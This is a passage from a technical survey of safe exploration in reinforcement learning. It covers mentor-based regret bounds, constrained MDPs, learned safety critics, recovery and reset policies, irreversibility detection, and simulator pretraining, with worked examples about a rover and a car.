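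Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear, but only just when a state has many features. These figures leave out constants and logarithms:

| Features $n$ | Power of $T$ | Share of steps with a question, $T=10^6$ | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 3 | 7/8 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The agent has to cover the space with the mentor's answers. At a spacing of 0.1, it needs about ten answers for a line of length 1, a hundred for a square and ten billion for a ten-dimensional cube. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same regret exponent in 2012 for infinite MDPs in which the agent can always recover. Irreversible moves therefore do not worsen the rate if there is a mentor, although Ortner and Ryabko measure regret against the best policy. Plaut and colleagues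 expect that data collected beforehand could considerably reduce the number of answers needed.

Even with one feature ($d=1$), the guarantee becomes useful only for very long runs. With $L=1$, and leaving out constants and the smoothness term, the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe is 0.44 for a run of a million steps and 0.03 for a run of $10^{12}$ steps.

### When the mentor is absent or wrong

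The theorem assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. It limits the expected number of questions but not their timing. A rover that meets an unfamiliar slope during a radio blackout would have to wait for an answer. That works only when waiting is safe, which it would not be for a car on ice.

The mentor's policy must also be a fixed rule that gives one action for each state, and that rule must belong to a class the agent knows. A human who drives straight on a slope one day and zigzags on an equally steep slope the next breaks this assumption. Kosoy, and separately Cohen and Hutter, allow a mentor who acts at random.

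If the mentor is dangerous, the guarantee still holds but is worthless. A mentor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster at every step survives 10,000 steps with a probability of about 0.00005, and an agent that does equally well has no regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if there is no such mentor.

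A mentor who is competent only in familiar places may be unable to help the rover after a mistake. The rover may end up in a canyon where the mentor has never driven, and the mentor's answers there may be guesses. The regret bound still holds, because it already counts the chance that the rover leaves the states where the mentor would be. Kosoy's guarantee requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including such canyons.

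### When similar states are not equally dangerous

The rover with one feature compares slopes by steepness alone. Suppose the mentor also considers the type of ground and zigzags on loose gravel even at a steepness of 0.3. The rover asks at 0.30 on firm ground, and the mentor tells it to drive straight. It later drives straight down a gravel slope at 0.31 without asking, because its distance measure treats the two slopes as nearly the same.

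The designers could add looseness as a second feature. The rover would then ask on gravel, but the exponent of $T$ would rise from 3/4 to 5/6. Each added feature makes the agent ask more, even if it turns out not to matter for safety, but leaving out one that does matter can be fatal.

Plaut and colleagues require the agent to compute the distance to the nearest recorded state, but not to know the features explicitly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem. In their example of a spot on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to count as far apart.

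A steep edge is less of a problem here than it was for SafeMDP, because the agent does not use $L$, so the designer cannot set it too low. But the true $L$ multiplies the regret bound, so with one feature, making $L$ ten times as large means the agent must run about 10,000 times as long for the same guarantee.

The smoothness assumption is also restrictive. If every move has one certain result, as on the rover's original map, each state the rover can enter must have a baseline probability of at least $\sigma$. With seven states, $\sigma$ can be at most 1/7. With infinitely many, no positive $\sigma$ works. The theorem then covers only classes with finite Littlestone dimension, so it doesn't cover the mentor's simple rule about steepness.

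### Doing no better than the mentor

Regret against a mentor sets a lower standard than regret against the best policy. If the mentor moves back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever, a rover that does the same has zero regret and earns nothing, although the loop would earn 1/4 per step. The algorithm ignores rewards, so the rover cannot learn that the loop is better. Kosoy's agent would find the loop if the advisor sometimes drove on at each state, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also outdo its mentor, but the computations it requires are infeasible for a realistic environment.

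## Learning from data which states are dangerous

Safe seeds, smoothness constants and mentors all give an agent information about danger before it meets any. Most methods based on neural networks do without them. The agent receives a signal when it fails, such as when a robot falls over, and has to learn which states and actions lead to failure. It therefore needs examples of failure, and the designer has to decide where those failures may happen.

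### What a cost budget allows

Much of this work starts from the constrained MDP (CMDP), in which each step has a cost $c$ as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb E^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

The budget $d$ limits the average cost over episodes. Suppose a warehouse robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, and it incurs a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a shelf. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, the robot may brush against a shelf for 25 steps in every episode. It may also avoid the shelves in 39 episodes out of 40, and in the remaining one knock a shelf over and lie against it for all 1,000 steps. Both policies have an average cost of 25, so under the CMDP the better one is whichever earns more reward.

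Raising the cost of accidents makes them rarer but does not rule them out, as the example of crashes under SOOPER's budget showed. Oh and colleagues note that their requirement of no failures corresponds to a budget of exactly zero or an infinite cost. In addition, the constraint applies only to the agent's final policy, so the policies it tries while learning may have far higher costs.

### A critic that predicts failure

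To limit failures during learning as well, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure under the current policy. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. The estimates should satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. Training moves each estimate towards the right-hand side, so a failure first raises the estimates for the actions just before it and later those for earlier actions. The agent then avoids every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ and chooses among the rest.

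A failure $k$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^k$ in the risk estimate, so the discount factor determines how early the agent reacts. For example, suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and needs 25 metres to stop. If its policy would drive straight on, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the estimate exceeds the threshold $\epsilon=0.1$ when the car is 42 metres from the wall. With $\gamma=0.7$ the estimate exceeds the threshold only at 12 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s even under full braking.

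The estimates also depend on the behaviour in the data. Suppose the pit counts as a failure, $\gamma=0.9$, and the rover in state 3 drives into the pit half the time and otherwise goes home to state 0. The estimate is 0.9 for the pit move and 0.44 for the move home, because a rover that goes home returns to state 3 four steps later and may then drive into the pit. A threshold of 0.1 would block both moves. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this pessimism by training the critic on runs that obey its threshold. Once the rover stops driving into the pit, the estimate for going home falls to zero.

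The agent first learns in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, and then uses the critic while it learns a new task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and manipulation with a five-fingered hand, it had substantially fewer accidents on the new tasks than standard methods and earlier methods designed for safety.

An agent that only blocks actions has no good option when every action exceeds the threshold. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a second policy that learns to minimize the critic's estimate. This recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action that is too risky. Both the critic and the recovery policy start from recorded examples of violations, which people can stage under supervision. Designers know in advance where the backup policies described earlier keep the agent safe, but they have no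 such assurance for a learned recovery policy.

If the task policy proposes the pit move and the recovery policy drives the rover home instead, recording only the move home gives the task policy no feedback on its proposal, so it may keep proposing the pit move. The algorithm therefore stores the outcome under the proposed action, and the task policy learns as if the pit move led home. In six simulated domains, Recovery RL traded task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and on a physical robot 3 times more efficiently.

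### Predicting the worst moment

A sum of costs allows good steps to offset bad ones if the cost can be negative. Let $h(s)$ be a margin that is positive exactly in failure states and rises as the agent approaches them. A run with the margins −3, −2, +1 and −3 includes a failure, but the sum is −7. A reachability critic predicts the largest future margin instead, which here is +1. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, train it towards the target

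$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s')+\gamma\max\{h(s'),\,R(s',a')\},$$

where $R$ is the critic's own estimate. Because the margin varies continuously, near misses also teach the agent something, while a yes-or-no signal stays at zero until the first failure.

Their method first trains a safety policy in a simulator where it can start anywhere. It then freezes that policy and trains a separate policy to reach goals. The safety policy takes over when the reachability critic predicts that $h$ will rise too close to zero, or when a second critic predicts that returning to a safe region would take too many steps. Both predictions use the worst 10% of the critics' predicted outcomes. Using the reachability critic alone gave catastrophic results in preliminary tests.

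The researchers counted every mistake in the second phase. On a cart that balances a pole, the worst of 12 runs had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps. On a simulated drone, the worst of nine runs had 7 in a million steps, and some runs had none. A standard learner without the safety policy made far more mistakes on both, but on the cart it reached about 98% of the goals, while the safe method reached 70%. The safe method reached fewer partly because some goals lay close to the track's end. Stricter thresholds eliminated the cart's mistakes in every run but left many more goals unreached. The counts exclude pretraining, which took 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone.

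### Counting violations during training

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to test whether agents can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training. It offered simulated robot tasks at several levels of difficulty, with constrained algorithms as baselines. The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* describes it as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a successor with more varied environments and tasks.

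Oh and colleagues used two Safety-Gymnasium tasks to compare violations after equal amounts of training. In Goal, a simulated car has to reach a target without touching pillars or a wall. In Circle, it has to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. The table covers 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five runs of each method.

| Method | Violations on Goal | Violations on Circle |
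|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization, which uses a cost budget | most | second most |
| Soft actor-critic, a standard learner whose episode ends at a violation | second most | most |
| Soft actor-critic with a filter based on a learned critic | fewer, but not zero | fewer, but not zero |
| Soft actor-critic with a filter that simulates ahead | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the two filters therefore achieved the violation-free training described earlier. Like the earlier backup check, it simulates a fallback policy after each proposed action, but its fallback policy is learned. The known safe state is a car at rest. Its zero violations thus depend on an accurate simulation and on prior knowledge of a safe state. Without the simulated check, errors in the neural network led to violations. The counts also exclude any violations that occurred while the filters were learning, because counting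 begins when the task policy starts to learn.

Most of these differences would not be visible from final scores alone. On Goal, Constrained Policy Optimization eventually matched the other methods' return, but it needed many more steps and had more violations than any of them.

### Learning from the order of events

Some failures give the agent no signal, as when a robot pushes an object out of its own reach, perhaps without noticing anything unusual. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) detect such moves from unlabeled recorded experience. If one event comes before another but never after it, the step between them is probably hard to undo.

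They train a network to look at two states from the same run, in shuffled order, and predict which came first. For an action $a$ in state $s$ that leads to $s'$, the score $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that $s$ comes after $s'$, averaged over possible next states. If $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ is the true probability that the agent returns to $s$ under its policy $\pi$, then

$$\phi_\pi(s,a)\le 2\,\bar\phi_\pi(s,a).$$

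A score of 0.01 therefore means at most a 2% chance of return, but only under the policy that generated the data. Suppose that policy takes every action with probability at least $\rho$. If some other policy could undo the move with certainty within $K$ steps, the score must be at least $\rho^K/2$. With $\rho=0.05$ and $K=3$, this lower bound is about 0.00006, so a move can score 0.01 even if there is a simple way back that the agent rarely tried.

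On the rover's map, state 3 never comes after state 4, so the pit move scores zero. The moves on the loop score about one half in long runs. In practice, the network is trained only on pairs of states within a limited number of steps of each other, which can make reversible moves look irreversible. If a rover always drives the loop, state 3 comes one step after state 2, and state 2 comes three steps after state 3. With a window of two steps, the training pairs would include 2 before 3 but never 3 before 2, and the same would happen for every move on the loop.

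Grinsztajn and colleagues use the score in two ways. Their exploration method subtracts reward for moves that look hard to undo, so an agent may still make them if the gain is large enough. Their control method rejects such moves and samples again from the policy. They tested the control method in a grid world where stepping on grass ruins it permanently. The agent first learned the scores from a random policy's runs. It then reached its goal without ruining any grass during its own training, though it learned more slowly. The random policy had presumably ruined some grass while generating the data.

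### Resets and requests for help

An agent can also learn to undo its moves. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy's value function estimates how well that policy could return the agent to the start. When a proposed action makes this value too low, the agent aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over. In experiments, this reduced both manual resets and actions that led to irreversible states. The *REVERSAL-BENCH* tests described earlier showed the method's limit, since no learned reset can overcome a pull stronger than the robot's motors.

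Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, accept that an exploring agent will sometimes get stuck. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and requests a reset when the classifier gives the current state less than a 50% chance of being reversible, so nobody has to watch the robot in the meantime. Before the reset, the agent takes some random steps to collect more examples of irreversible states.

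A person provides the classifier's labels at each reset. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state in the run is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the point where it got stuck. The person judges whether the middle state of the run is reversible, then repeats this on the half that contains the change. A run of 25,000 steps takes about 15 labels. For every step in an irreversible state, the agent also receives a reward lower than any the task can give, so it learns to avoid these states.

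In a simulated maze, PAINT needed about 3,300 labels to cover 200,000 states. It needed 80 and 124 resets in two simulated robot-arm tasks, or roughly one every 25,000 steps, and about 750 for a running robot that could flip onto its back. Leave No Trace and a version of Grinsztajn and colleagues' exploration method needed many more resets on the arm tasks. PAINT still relies on someone who can rescue the agent, so if the rover asks for help from the bottom of the pit, there must be a crane to lift it out.

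### Starts that no policy can survive

Some failures are unavoidable. A car that starts 10 metres from a wall at 20 m/s will hit it whatever the agent does, while one that starts 30 metres away can avoid it with a good policy. An agent that has not learned to brake crashes in both cases and can't tell which crash was avoidable.

Training that concentrates on the hardest starting conditions runs into trouble if they include one from which no policy can stay safe. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the largest set of starting conditions in which one policy can always stay safe. A starting condition $\theta$ may specify the initial state, the dynamics (an icy road, for example) and the definition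 of failure. Their algorithm, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, learns this set and the policy together.

The evidence is lopsided. In an environment without randomness, a single safe run proves that a start is survivable, but a crash proves nothing, because a better policy might have avoided it. The algorithm keeps a list of starts that some policy has survived and mixes them with the current policy's runs to train a classifier. Ideally, the classifier's output for $\theta$ is

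$$\frac{\alpha\,p_F(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,p^\pi(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)}{\alpha\,p_F(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\rho(\theta)},$$

where $p_F$ is the uniform density over the survived starts, $\rho$ is the density of starts in current training, $p^\pi(\theta)$ is the current policy's chance of surviving $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the mixture. Suppose that an earlier policy survived a start and the current one always crashes there. If the two densities are equal and $\alpha=0.9$, the output is still 0.9. For an impossible start it is 0.

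A start that is survivable but unsolved also gets 0, so the classifier cannot distinguish impossible starts from those this agent cannot yet survive. The algorithm therefore draws some starts from those the classifier rejects, some from those the agent once survived but now handles badly, and the rest from the designer's original distribution. In a test with a hopping robot, a third of the samples came to concentrate on a small gap between two platforms once the robot had mastered the rest, and it eventually learned to cross the gap.

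So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. Coverage means the starts that the policy can make safe, and they judged difficulty by how well an agent trained on randomly varied conditions performed. Since nobody knows the true set of survivable starts, they counted a start as survivable if at least one of the tested methods survived it. Removing the deliberate exploration sharply reduced coverage, and removing the practice on forgotten starts made training unstable.

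The result applies to the policy after training. During training, the algorithm selects starting states from which it predicts a crash, so the method is suitable only for a simulator. It also requires deterministic dynamics. A car driven recklessly on ice may avoid a crash by luck, so one safe run would not prove that its starting state is safe. The training scheme is guaranteed to converge only under conditions that neural networks may not meet.

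### Least reliable where the agent has never been

A learned critic gives an estimate for every state, including states absent from its training data. Where those data are sparse, the estimate depends on how the network happens to generalise. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues examined the cart's failures in their preferred setting and found that the safety policy had taken over every time, but too late. In a typical failed run, the separately initialised critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in that region. One of the four pretrained safety policies led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

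The critics thus rely on smoothness, as SafeMDP does, but nobody has to specify a Lipschitz constant to limit how quickly danger can change. A network trained only on data from firm ground could miss the sand trap beyond state 3, just as the Gaussian process did.

If the critic underestimates a danger, the agent enters the dangerous state, fails and learns from the failure, which doesn't help a rover that cannot recover. If the critic overestimates the danger, the agent avoids the state and never collects the data that would correct the error. PAINT's maze classifier eventually marked nearly everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This did no harm in the maze because the agent needed only the route.

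Xie and colleagues also bound the reward that an agent loses through classifier errors, in terms of the largest error $\delta$ in any state:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2\,\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the extra penalty for irreversible states. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and a small penalty, the bound allows a loss of 200 for an error of 0.01, twice the maximum possible return. An average error of 0.01 would be excellent for a classifier, but the bound applies only if the error is that small in every state, including states without labels.

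Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest switching to the safety policy sooner when the critics disagree, and continuing to train that policy during exploration. Switching sooner helps only if the critics disagree about unfamiliar states, and critics trained on the same safe states may all predict that unfamiliar ones are safe too.

### Moving the failures into a simulator

A simulator lets an agent experience failures safely before deployment, in as many states as the designers can anticipate. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) tested this on a small scale in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. Their agent practised on a harmless 10-by-10 grid with a moving obstacle, where a classifier learned to recognise, with 92% accuracy, states from which a collision could follow within two steps. In three new 15-by-15 grids, the agent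 explored freely until the classifier flagged a state, then followed a fixed rule to stand still or step out of the obstacle's path. It had significantly fewer collisions than an agent that explored at random throughout.

The new grids had similar dynamics to the practice grid, with an obstacle that moved up and down in the same way. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues likewise rely on a drone usually handling the same way wherever it is. If the real environment differs, failures in the simulator may not match the real ones. Suppose the simulated pit has a slope gentle enough to climb. The rover falls in many times during practice, gets out each time, and correctly learns that the simulated pit is harmless. More practice would only make it more certain. The simulator can also omit a connection, and then no simulated run will use it.
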